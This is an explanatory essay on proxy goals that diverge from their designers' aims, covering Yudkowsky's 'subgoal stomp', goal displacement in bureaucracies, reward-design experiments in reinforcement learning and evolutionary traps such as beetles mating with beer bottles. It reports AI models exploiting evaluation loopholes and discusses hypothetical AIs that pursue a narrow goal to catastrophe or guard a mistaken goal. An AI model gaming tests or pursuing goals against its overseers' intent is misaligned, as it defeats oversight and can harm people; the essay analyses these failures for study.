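# Proxy goals that diverge from their designer's aim, in self-modifying systems and in biological selection

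## What does it mean for a proxy goal to diverge from its designer's aim?

A proxy goal is a goal, reward or test that stands in for a designer's aim because the two usually go together. They diverge when behaviour that does well on the proxy stops serving the aim or starts to damage it. This can happen wherever someone steers a system by targets or rewards, such as in offices, in training artificial intelligence (AI) and, if "designer" is used loosely, in animal evolution.

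Suppose a manager wants good software. Quality is hard to measure, so she pays her staff a bonus for every bug they find and fix. GreaterWrong's *Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki entry written for people who work on AI safety, describes the likely result: testers and developers work together to produce as many easily found and easily fixed bugs as they can. The staff do what the bonus pays for and the number of fixes rises, but the software gets no better. It may well get worse, since some of the planted bugs will probably stay in. AI models now do something similar with tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have come to exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

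### Supergoals and subgoals

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) distinguishes supergoals from subgoals in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to build an AI that benefits people. An agent wants a supergoal for its own sake, and wants a subgoal only because it expects the subgoal to serve a supergoal. For example, a commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do the job, and does the job to make money. Each of these goals is a subgoal of the one after it, so most of them are both means and ends.

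In an orderly goal system a subgoal has no worth of its own. It borrows its worth from the goal above it, discounted by the chance of getting there:

value of the subgoal = probability that it leads to the goal above × value of that goal

Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of this. If taking some action is worth 14.81 more than not taking it, then an event with an 83% chance of leading to that action is worth 12.29. If the action's advantage later shrinks to 10.06, the event's worth automatically falls to 8.35. If the event would no longer lead to the action at all, it loses this worth and stops being a subgoal.

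For the manager, fixing bugs is a subgoal: she wants fixes because they normally improve the program. Once the staff start planting bugs, a fix only restores what they broke, so the probability in the formula falls towards zero. If she knew, her desire for fixes would fall with it. The bonus stays the same for planted and real bugs because she gave her staff a fixed sum, calculated from the formula on the day she wrote the scheme, rather than the formula itself.

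Proxies can still be useful. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Even at a billion moves a second, no program could follow every position to a certain win or loss, so Deep Blue also scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features of the board. Pieces matter in chess only because they help a player win, but counting them works because the player with more pieces usually wins.

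### Wrong from the start, or displaced later

A system can come to pursue a proxy at the expense of the aim by two routes.

One way a proxy goal diverges is that the system has the wrong goal from the start. This happens when the designer takes something that is a subgoal for her and makes it the system's supergoal. The bug bonus is an example, because the scheme never made software quality one of the staff's goals, so no later corruption of their goals was needed. In GreaterWrong's AI example, a designer who believes smiles are the most worthwhile thing in the world tells a very powerful AI to maximise their number. The AI covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. It is carrying out the goal as written, with no wish to outwit anyone.

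The other route is goal displacement, in which someone starts with the right goal but comes to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, to the detriment of the original goal, or supergoal. The manager, for example, began counting fixes because she cared about quality. Five years later, her reports and her standing with the board depend on the count, and when customers complain she points to the chart. GreaterWrong's human example is a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better but, after years of effort, cares only about the money and takes little pleasure in anything it buys.

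Sociologists described this pattern long before it became a common concern about machines. An essay from 1940, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), explains how it arises in government offices and large firms. An office that must run reliably needs officials who follow the rules. To be safe, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires, as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. The officials' devotion then shifts from the organisation's purpose to the details of its rules, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". When a case arises that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, the official applies them anyway. The discipline that makes the office efficient in general therefore makes it inefficient in particular cases. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) had already described groups in which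 means turn into ends.

His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The authorities ruled that the Antarctic voyage had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag as a member of an American expedition. Presumably the residence rule existed to pick out people with a real attachment to the country. The officials followed the rule in Balchen's case, although accepting him would have served its purpose.

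Merton also borrowed an example from the critic Kenneth Burke. Chickens learn that a bell means food, and one day the farmer rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter. The chickens haven't changed, but their habit now kills them because conditions are no longer like those in which they learned it. This matters for both routes because a proxy can be in place for a long time before it does any damage. In the first weeks of the bonus scheme, there are plenty of real bugs, nobody has yet thought of planting any, and the manager gets what she hoped for. An observer who looked only at these results couldn't tell that the wrong goal was already there.

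### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

Yudkowsky used the term "subgoal stomp" for a subgoal that overrides the supergoal it should serve. In a scenario from section 5.2.6 of his study, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computation, and exterminates humanity in the process, presumably including the person who asked for the proof.

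In a system with an orderly goal structure, a proxy goal's divergence from its designer's aim is simply a mistake, like putting on shoes before socks but on a larger scale. Yudkowsky saw two obvious ways it could happen.

One cause of divergence is a short horizon. The AI has the right supergoal, which covers people's welfare, and it wants the proof only because somebody asked for one. But it judges the plan by its near consequences, either because it uses too little computation to look further or because it doesn't know enough about what people need. A manager who sincerely wants good software can make the same mistake by ordering a rushed batch of fixes by Friday and failing to see that they will break next month's release.

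Yudkowsky was not very worried about this possibility, for three reasons. First, a crude check, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, could trigger further thought. Second, a system clever enough to convert planets should be clever enough to notice that doing so would kill its users. Third, if such errors were a serious problem, many harmless ones would appear in the laboratory first. The second reply is good, but only because the AI in this version already cares about people, so noticing the harm is enough to stop it. The third assumes that small failures resemble large ones and that developers heed them.

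A proxy goal can also diverge when the programmer hands over a subgoal without the purpose behind it. In this case, the programmer makes the proof a supergoal, perhaps the only one. The programmer understood that there has to be somebody to report the answer to, and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people for it. Yudkowsky called this a "lossy transmission" because the AI receives the goal without this context. Better foresight doesn't help in this case, because an AI that foresees the deaths has no reason to count them against the plan.

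He thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could produce the scenario in its pure form. The bug bonus is a milder form of the same mistake, and he found milder forms common, especially among people who wanted to control AI by giving it firm orders. They treated sensitivity to context as a loophole and hoped to close it by making the order unconditional. He thought this gained nothing, because the system was no more likely to understand what they meant and had lost the information it needed to determine when to stop.

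The hypothesis is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found working with its model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Finding the proof caused no catastrophe, but this is little evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, which concerned a far more powerful system with a goal cut off from its purpose.

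We can learn more about proxies from how the proof was checked. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. But a Lean file that passes its checks proves only that some theorem follows, and that theorem might not be the one people wanted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this. Before relying on the checks, they put the standard statement of the hypothesis in its own file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

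The manager has no such tool for "good software". In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If he is right, proxies will be riskiest where the aim has no definite test and people have to use a rough one.

### How the later definition differs

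GreaterWrong's entry, last edited in 2020, also lists two types of subgoal stomp, but only one matches either of Yudkowsky's two causes. In that type, "subgoal specified as supergoal", the system receives a goal without its purpose. The other type, "supergoal replacement", is goal displacement in a machine. The designer installs the right supergoal, but a bug later lets a subgoal take its place. The entry's list omits Yudkowsky's other cause, the short horizon.

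A better forecast corrects an AI with a short horizon, because the AI still has the right goal and has only miscalculated. If an AI's original goal has been replaced, a better forecast only helps it pursue the new one.

The 2001 text comes close to describing replacement when it discusses habituation, the worry that shortcuts which promote a subgoal will pile up until the system follows them where they make no sense. Yudkowsky deliberately chose an example of a mistake no human would make. For eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day she asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to starting its answer with "six", replies "six-thirteen". He expected an AI to see such habits as faults and guard against them, for instance by recording why each shortcut exists so that it stops using the shortcut when the reason no longer applies. But he thought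 habits in the decisions that modify the goal system itself could be catastrophic, and that designers should never permit them.

GreaterWrong similarly states confidently that a sufficiently intelligent system will not let its supergoals change, since most changes would make it less likely to fulfil its current goals. An earlier wording, in the edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Subgoal Stomp*, adds that a bug might still allow the shift. The argument is plausible for a system that can inspect its goals and notices when they are about to change. It does not reassure us about goals that were wrong from the start, because a system that protects its supergoals will protect a mistaken one just as firmly. Yudkowsky listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the tendencies for designers to avoid, partly because he wanted an AI that could outgrow its designers' errors.

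### Self-modification, training and selection

Proxies and aims come apart in three settings, and the manager's office can stand in for each.

In self-modification, a system changes its own code, weights, memory, tools or goals. Suppose staff earn a bonus for each bug they fix and may edit the program that counts the fixes. They can raise their bonus without planting bugs to fix, by making the program count every fix twice. The classic real case is Eurisko, an early AI program that could rewrite its own rules.

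Goals can next diverge when the designer builds or trains parts. If the manager hires a newcomer and trains him using only the bonus, he may come to care about the money, the number of fixes, her approval or the satisfaction of a quick repair. Each of these would produce much the same record of fixes, so she can't tell from the record which one he cares about. AI developers face a similar problem with the learned goal, which is the goal a trained system actually pursues.

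In the third setting, selection, nobody assigns a goal. Suppose the firm pays no bonus, but each year keeps the programmers with the most fixes and dismisses the rest. After a few years, the staff will be people whose habits produce a lot of fixes. Some will be careful debuggers, while others will be sloppy coders who constantly have to fix their own bugs.

Natural selection resembles the last of these, with genes in place of employment contracts. It favours inclusive fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Calling this evolution's "aim" is shorthand, since mutations are accidental and genes don't plan ahead. Yudkowsky gives one reason the shorthand is tempting, in a story about primitive single-celled blobs. A blob that drifts away from its crowded neighbours finds more food and multiplies, whether it got there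 by swimming or because its shape catches the current. People normally see a purpose when many different starting points lead to the same result, as they do here.

He shows the limits of the shorthand with an imaginary creature that does arithmetic and prospers whenever it turns a number it meets into 67. It adds 5 to 62 and 4 to 63, so an observer concludes that it is aiming at 67. Then it meets 61 and adds 8, making 69. This baffles the observer, but the creature has only separate reflexes, each of which spread because it happened to work, and it has none yet for 61. If the best number changed to 68, the reflexes would change one at a time, over generations. In 1992, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the general point that organisms carry out adaptations and do not themselves try to maximise fitness.

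The GreaterWrong entry describes evolution as an optimisation process rather than an agent. Humans value survival, health, social status and curiosity, which tended to spread their ancestors' genes, but inclusive fitness is not one of their goals. The entry counts this as a subgoal stomp. If so, it belongs with the cases where the goals were wrong from the start, because people never had fitness as a goal that something else could displace. There is also no one in the manager's position, whose intention could be frustrated. When people use contraception, their behaviour departs from a pattern of which genes spread in the past and which did not, and biologists have to reconstruct that pattern.

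## Why would evolution or an engineer install proxy goals instead of the aim itself?

The manager paid for bug fixes because she could not measure software quality. Designers of AI systems often have the same problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally models a designer whose preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent pursues a proxy reward that only approximates them.

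A proxy can be worth installing even when the aim is clear, though. Economists and computer scientists have shown, with proofs and simulations, that an agent with limited knowledge or reasoning often serves an aim better if it also wants something else. An animal that ate only after working out how each meal would affect its number of surviving offspring would probably starve, while one that likes food does well. The same work helps explain why proxies go wrong later. The best proxy depends on what the agent gets wrong, so it may stop being the best when the agent's knowledge or surroundings change.

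### A liking that corrects a mistaken estimate

Why do people enjoy eating and sex, when only successful descendants count in evolution? Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answered with a model of a single choice. An agent can accept an option, such as a meal, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. Success might mean living long enough to reproduce. The true gain from accepting is

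Δ = p − q

and an agent that knew both probabilities should accept whenever Δ is above zero. This agent knows neither. It sees imperfect signs of each, such as how plentiful game is or whether a rival is guarding the food, and turns them into estimates. Call the estimated gain δ.

The agent values a success at 1. It may also have a built-in liking for the act of accepting, worth y whatever comes of it. (If y is below zero, it is an aversion.) Accepting is then worth y plus the estimate of p, and rejecting is worth the estimate of q, so the agent follows the rule

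accept when y + δ > 0.

Which y leads to the most successes? Raising y a little makes no difference to choices that the agent finds easy. It only tips the borderline ones, where y + δ was just below zero. If those borderline options do more good than harm on average, a slightly stronger liking brings more successes. If they do more harm, a slightly weaker one does. The best y is therefore the one at which borderline options are neutral on average:

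E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

Across the cases where the agent is indifferent, the true expected gain is zero. The result requires that options the agent rates more highly are never worse on average. If this holds, selection can reach the best y in small steps by favouring animals that like steak slightly more or less.

Setting y to zero in this formula shows that an agent needs no liking when the cases it is indifferent about really are neutral. An agent that reads its signs correctly always meets this condition. It will still make mistakes, because the signs are imperfect, but no liking could reduce them. An agent that misreads its signs could also meet the condition if its errors happened to cancel out exactly at the point of indifference, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any small change in the environment would undo this coincidence. So in practice y = 0 is best only for an agent that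 processes its information without error.

Suppose an agent always underestimates the value of eating by 0.1. If a meal would raise its chance of success by 0.05, the agent estimates −0.05 and, with no liking for food, refuses. Adding a liking of y = 0.1 exactly cancels the error, so the total is +0.05 and the agent eats. It still rightly refuses a meal close to a predator that would lower its chance of success by 0.04, because its estimate of −0.14 plus the liking comes to −0.04.

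If the agent's estimates become accurate, perhaps because it has learned more, it judges that the meal near the predator would lower its chance of success by 0.04, adds 0.1 for the pleasure of eating, and eats. It will now accept any meal that lowers its chance of success by less than 0.1.

One of Samuelson and Swinkels' own examples has a more striking result. The agent sees p perfectly, and p can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The chance of success from rejecting is always 1/3, but the agent's information about it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best liking turns out to be 1/3. From these figures one can work out how often the agent succeeds:

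| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ignorant of q, no liking | 50.0% |
| Ignorant of q, liking of 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Knows q, no liking | 55.6% |
| Knows q, liking of 1/3 | 50.0% |

An agent that learns the truth about q but keeps its old liking accepts every option, however bad, and does worse than it did before it learned this.

### Why strong likings can attach to minor things

In this model, liking an act makes up for the agent's errors about what the act leads to, so how much an animal likes something need not be proportional to its value for reproduction. An animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, doesn't need to enjoy courtship, even though courtship has great reproductive value.

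Only the error at the point of indifference matters, and it can differ from the average error. Suppose the true expected gain is 0.1 + 0.5t when the agent estimates a gain of t. The agent typically estimates 0.6, when the truth is 0.4, so it usually overrates the option. Yet the best liking is positive, at 0.2, because an option it rates at −0.2 is really neutral. In general, if the true expected gain is a + bt, the best liking y is a/b. When the agent's estimates carry little information, b is close to zero and the best liking becomes overwhelming. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can hold off for a few seconds, but the urge soon becomes too strong to resist, presumably because our ancestors rarely had good reasons to stop blinking.

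They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. If walking through a snake-infested swamp brings a fatal bite one time in 1,000, and eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise causes illness, the mushroom is more dangerous. But someone who eats the mushroom will probably get sick and stop, while someone who crosses the swamp daily gets no warning before the fatal bite. An inborn fear is therefore more useful for dangers that give no such warning.

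A single liking also has to serve in many situations, and the agent's errors differ between them. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt quite well but judge poorly whether to pass up a steak in front of him, because famine can follow decades of plenty. A strong liking for steak would send him on reckless hunts, and a weak one would let him leave good food uneaten. The best design in the model is a moderate liking, plus some discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. In one example the liking is 1/8 and the discomfort 1/4, so the total push towards a steak on the table is 3/8. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this ordinary temptation was useful, even though it causes trouble for dieters today.

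Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that likings fill a gap between estimated and true value. But they reject the claim, which they attribute to the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that the strength of a liking is unrelated to how much the act helps reproduction. The attribution is a little unfair, because Samuelson and Swinkels expect options with a high average value to attract strong likings. Korb and Brumley think likings evolved before the ability to predict. In their account, among creatures that couldn't predict, only those that liked helpful acts survived, and prediction later had to fit in with these likings. This is plausible but speculative, as they admit.

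Korb and Brumley also simulated the model, with agents on a grid that chose between two acts and passed their y to their offspring with slight mutations. In runs where forecasts never improved, the average liking reached 0.88 if agents underestimated the act, 0.74 if their forecasts were accurate and 0.72 if they overestimated it. The order fits the theory, but accurate forecasters should have needed no liking. They probably developed one because the simulation kept p and q constant. If one act is always better, any liking strong enough to secure that choice works equally well, and nothing stops it from growing. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial.

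### Why not better beliefs?

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutation and selection can adjust an agent's likings far more easily than its beliefs. Some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection favours whichever do best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy offspring. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does would take vastly more trial and error. They point out that basic grammar, of which people do seem to have some inborn knowledge, fits in a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. Individuals can't learn it by trial and error either, because nobody lives long enough to find out which nutrients produce healthy births.

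Likings also help individuals to learn. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considered a "bandit problem", in which somebody must choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. He showed that individuals with a utility function based on expected offspring can adapt quickly to any payoffs by following a rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities. But as Samuelson and Swinkels explain, people have so few children, and have them so late, that somebody who judged foods only by counting descendants would have too small a sample to learn from, whereas a liking for certain nutrients gives feedback at every meal. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's evolutionary stories ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary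 theory that lead to a rather different picture of human behaviour.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, start from the fact that a good choice needs information from two sources. Selection over many generations has captured information about what stays constant, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy. The individual can see what changes, such as where the food is today. Rayo and Robson treat nature as an employer who chooses the individual's utility function and then leaves him to act on what he sees, and they say explicitly that this is a metaphor for selection.

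Rayo and Robson consider two shortcuts unrealistic, one that would make proxies unnecessary and one that would make them trivial. In the first, people would be born knowing everything that selection had registered, so they could care about offspring alone. But nobody is born knowing, for instance, that a mate with a compatible immune system will bear fitter children, though such mates appear to smell good. In the second, people's likings would depend on every detail of their situation. Selection could then attach pleasure to the single right act in each situation, and people would be automata with no need to think.

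In the remaining case, the individual lacks nature's information and has likings that do not respond to local details. Rayo and Robson prove that a utility function of this form then leads to the best choice:

U = w + α(x, s)

Here w is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality. (They write it as y, which has a different meaning above.) The act is x, and s is the information about the world that selection has built in. The term α is a bonus or penalty on the act itself. Under their assumptions, someone who maximises U while knowing only the local facts chooses exactly as if he also knew s. Someone who cared only about offspring would almost always do worse.

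Suppose an animal must decide how much food to store for the winter, and its fitness falls with the square of its distance from the right amount. The ancestral record points to 10 units and this year's signs point to 20. If the record deserves three quarters of the weight, the best store is 12.5 units. The utility function that produces this is

U = w − 3(x − 10)²

where the 3 is the record's weight divided by the weight of the animal's own information (0.75 / 0.25). An animal that cared only about offspring would go by this year's signs and store 20. The penalty pulls it back to 12.5, which is right as long as its forecasts are as poor as its ancestors' were. If it later gets perfect forecasts, and 20 really is the right amount, the same penalty still holds it at 12.5.

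The penalty grows as the ancestral record becomes more reliable relative to the individual's own information. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers pose more danger in total because a hiker meets so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. A hiker has few good reasons to approach a polar bear but many to cross a river, so it makes sense for inherited fear to keep hikers away from bears while they use their own judgement about rivers.

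### Rewards for limited learners

Engineers face nature's side of this problem when they choose a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to decide what earns it. The obvious choice is to reward exactly what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether a different reward might work better. They defined the optimal reward as

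r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a learner that spends its life in a randomly chosen world with reward r, and F is the fitness score of that history. Rewarding fitness directly is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that. The experiments tested whether it does better.

One world was a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. All those that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst directly. The best penalty was small, at 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little. A proxy that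 is too strong can therefore do harm even in the conditions it was meant for.

In another world, food was in closed boxes and escaped soon after a box opened. For the first half of the agent's life there was no food, so nothing it did could earn fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes and had learned to open them by the time food appeared, while agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

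*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest difference in a smaller world, a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when a simulated bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it plans as though its current view were complete, so it forgets which corridors it has just searched. When rewarded only for eating, it expects worms where it found them before and gets stuck. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) ran the same world for longer and added an ideal agent that remembers where it has looked.

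| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) | Worms per step over 200,000 steps (Sorg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 | 0.0000086 |
| Random moves | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward, mostly for novelty | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Ideal agent with memory | not tested | 0.1153 |

When the bird was rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted, it found fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than if it had moved at random. When it was rewarded mostly for novelty, it reached about 65% of the ideal agent's score. The designer's aim was simple and exactly measurable here, so the proxy helped only because the bird had a poor memory.

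Sorg and colleagues then varied how far ahead an agent could plan, in a version of the world where it could see the worm. An agent that didn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could always plan a route to the worm, and no other reward improved on the designer's own. For agents between these two, the proxy helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's.

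If that is right, a proxy that helps a weak agent becomes unnecessary as the agent improves, and may start to limit its performance. The experiment did not test this directly, because Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth. A useful test would be to improve the agent while leaving the old reward in place.

Experiments also tested a change of surroundings. In one world, the agent couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart, and with the designer's reward it kept going in and out on the same side. In another, a giant fan blew it backwards. The best reward in both worlds penalised places where the agent's predictions kept failing, so the agent learned to take the long way round. The reward that worked best in the dark room scored 0.0782 in the windy world, against 0.0806 for the reward chosen for that world and 0.0335 for the designer's own. In both worlds the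 agent had the same weakness, a poor model of one part of its surroundings. A proxy can therefore keep working in a new context if the agent still has the limitation that the proxy makes up for.

Engineers can also use "shaping rewards", a safer kind of extra reward that speeds up learning without altering which behaviour is best. A learner that eventually finds the best behaviour therefore still serves the original reward. But Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee is of little use to an agent that can never find the best behaviour. The forgetful bird needs a lasting taste for novelty, which can later conflict with the aim.

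### Letting rewards evolve

These experiments searched through lists of rewards and picked the highest scorer, which natural selection does not do. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, came closer to biology. Their agents move around a flat world, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving. Agents with plenty of energy are more likely to reproduce, and old or hungry ones are more likely to die. A child inherits two numbers from its parent, with small mutations, that set how rewarding it finds food and movement. It must learn to forage from scratch.

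The numbers started close to zero, and each of five runs lasted 300 to 400 generations. A clear liking for food evolved in all five. Movement became slightly unpleasant in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly pleasant in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a love of movement helps newborns, which have to explore before they have found any food, but hinders adults that already know how to forage, in which case the proxy stops being useful within an agent's lifetime.

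When poisonous food was added, the agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, even though they lost energy by doing so. This reward was smaller than the one for normal food. Selection also had little effect when food was easy to find. In a smaller and richer world, the agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and their liking for food rarely became strong. Selection seems to have fixed the one reward on which survival depended and left the others to drift. This is evidence against reading every animal taste as a finely tuned correction, which the economic models might encourage.

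*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) later added predators to a similar world, where agents again inherit their rewards but must each learn their own skills. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), simulated creatures earn reward for gaining energy and a bonus for dividing, so a creature can learn to keep dividing even when this is bad for the population. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) instead rewards agents directly for the survival of their genes. An agent earns a point for each related genotype alive, multiplied by that genotype's genetic similarity to its own. This is possible because the simulation can count every copy and give the agent the total, a signal no animal receives.

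Engineers now evolve rewards for practical use as well. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model writes a new reward function by combining and mutating parts of the two best performers. *Habitats* (2026) keeps the rewards that survive, together with the behaviour that agents learned from them, and trains new agents on each new reward. Such methods can find useful proxies that no engineer would have thought of, but they still need a measure of which rewards did well. If that measure is itself a poor proxy, like the count of bug fixes, a better search will only find rewards that score higher on it.

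### What the models assume

Both economic models keep the aim itself in the agent's utility function, alongside the proxies. Samuelson and Swinkels' agent values a success at 1, and Rayo and Robson's agent values offspring directly. This limits the harm the proxies can do. In the eating example, the agent with accurate estimates accepts meals that lower its chance of success by up to 0.1 but refuses anything worse. Real animals have only the proxies, so the models probably understate how far behaviour can stray from what selection favours.

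They also assume that selection has had time to find the best liking in a world whose statistics stay the same. Samuelson and Swinkels' agent makes only one decision, and its success does not depend on what others do. Korb and Brumley add that the agent has no memory, and that the model counts an individual's own reproduction where it should count inclusive fitness, so it can't explain why animals help their relatives. The basic result that likings can make up for ignorance still holds, but nobody should use the formulas to calculate how strong a particular human appetite ought to be.

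The models also don't specify how fast likings adjust when the world changes. Rayo and Robson claim only that their mechanism worked well for hunter-gatherers, and say that it may no longer work well in modern conditions, especially because of contraception. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people can make some of the adjustment themselves by treating a strong feeling as evidence about the past. A pregnant woman who is suddenly disgusted by a food has some reason to avoid it, even if she can't say why, since some such foods contain toxins that reach the fetus. But an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter reflects a risk of famine that most of their readers no longer face.

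## Why do addictive and exaggerated stimuli capture evolved drives?

Animals evolved to like cues, such as sweetness or the colour of a mate, that used to accompany some benefit. Anything that produces the cue can attract an animal, even if no benefit follows, and an exaggerated cue may attract it more than the natural one does. Addictive drugs bypass these cues and act on the brain chemistry through which animals learn what is worth pursuing.

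### Giant eggs and beer bottles

The biologist Niko Tinbergen called exaggerated cues supernormal stimuli. In his experiments, birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs rather than their own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of the parent's head.

The psychologist John Staddon suggested in 1975 that such mistakes are possible because selection acted against errors in only one direction. A bird that preferred undersized eggs would have wasted effort on eggs that were unlikely to hatch. But no nest contained an egg the size of a football, so preferring bigger eggs without limit did no harm. That preference worked as well as a rule that specified the right size, and was probably simpler to build.

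Male jewel beetles in Western Australia fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. They make a more dangerous mistake when they try to mate with beer bottles. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two males trying this with a bottle in September 1981, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), they suggested that the brown colour and the light reflecting off small bumps in the glass had set off the males' mating behaviour.

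They also ran a small test, described in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). They put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers moved them. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) reports that one male held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles were dry, so beer wasn't what attracted him. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles because ants had been dragging the males off.

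Gwynne's explanation is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so an occasional mating error does a male little harm. When nearly everything large, brown and shiny is a female, a male loses little by mounting anything that looks like that, and he may miss his chance if he hesitates. Where people throw away bottles, the same eagerness can kill males because they try to mate with the bottles.

### Two ways for a cue to mislead

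An "evolutionary trap" occurs when a sudden change in the environment makes a once reliable response harmful. The biologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman used the term in 2002, and Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih developed the theory further in 2013. A trap can arise because a cue has become stronger or because it no longer predicts the benefit.

Suppose an insect lays its eggs on whichever surface reflects the most polarised light, which is normally water. A pond scores 5 for polarised reflection, and most eggs laid there hatch. If someone builds a road that scores 8, the insect lays on the road and the eggs die, although most would still have hatched in the pond. If instead there is no road but a chemical leak poisons the pond, the pond still scores 5, so the insect lays there and its eggs die. A duller road surface would solve the first problem, but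 the second requires cleaner water or a different cue.

*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes aquatic insects that lay eggs on roads and buildings, which reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do. Bobolinks, North American grassland birds, follow a cue that no longer reliably predicts a safe nest site. They nest in hayfields that look as good as ever, but many farmers now mow before the chicks can fly. Some traps combine both causes: a beer bottle gives a male beetle a stronger mating cue than a female does, and mating with it produces no offspring.

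*Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that a migrating bird has little time to pick a breeding site and must rely on signs such as vegetation. Learning can sometimes correct a bad choice, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some animals choose only once in their lives, and that natural selection is often too slow to keep up with changes that people cause.

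*Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) modelled a species spread over many patches of habitat. Traps did the most damage to the species when they made up a large share of the patches, attracted animals strongly and greatly reduced their fitness. A few bottles by a roadside are therefore unlikely to threaten the jewel beetle as a species.

Researchers rarely apply this theory to people and usually speak of "evolutionary mismatch" instead. *Evolution of the polycrisis* argues that the different term may have kept them from asking which cues hold people in a trap. That question is useful for food and drugs, where companies and dealers can keep adjusting the cue.

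### Rewarding the brain directly

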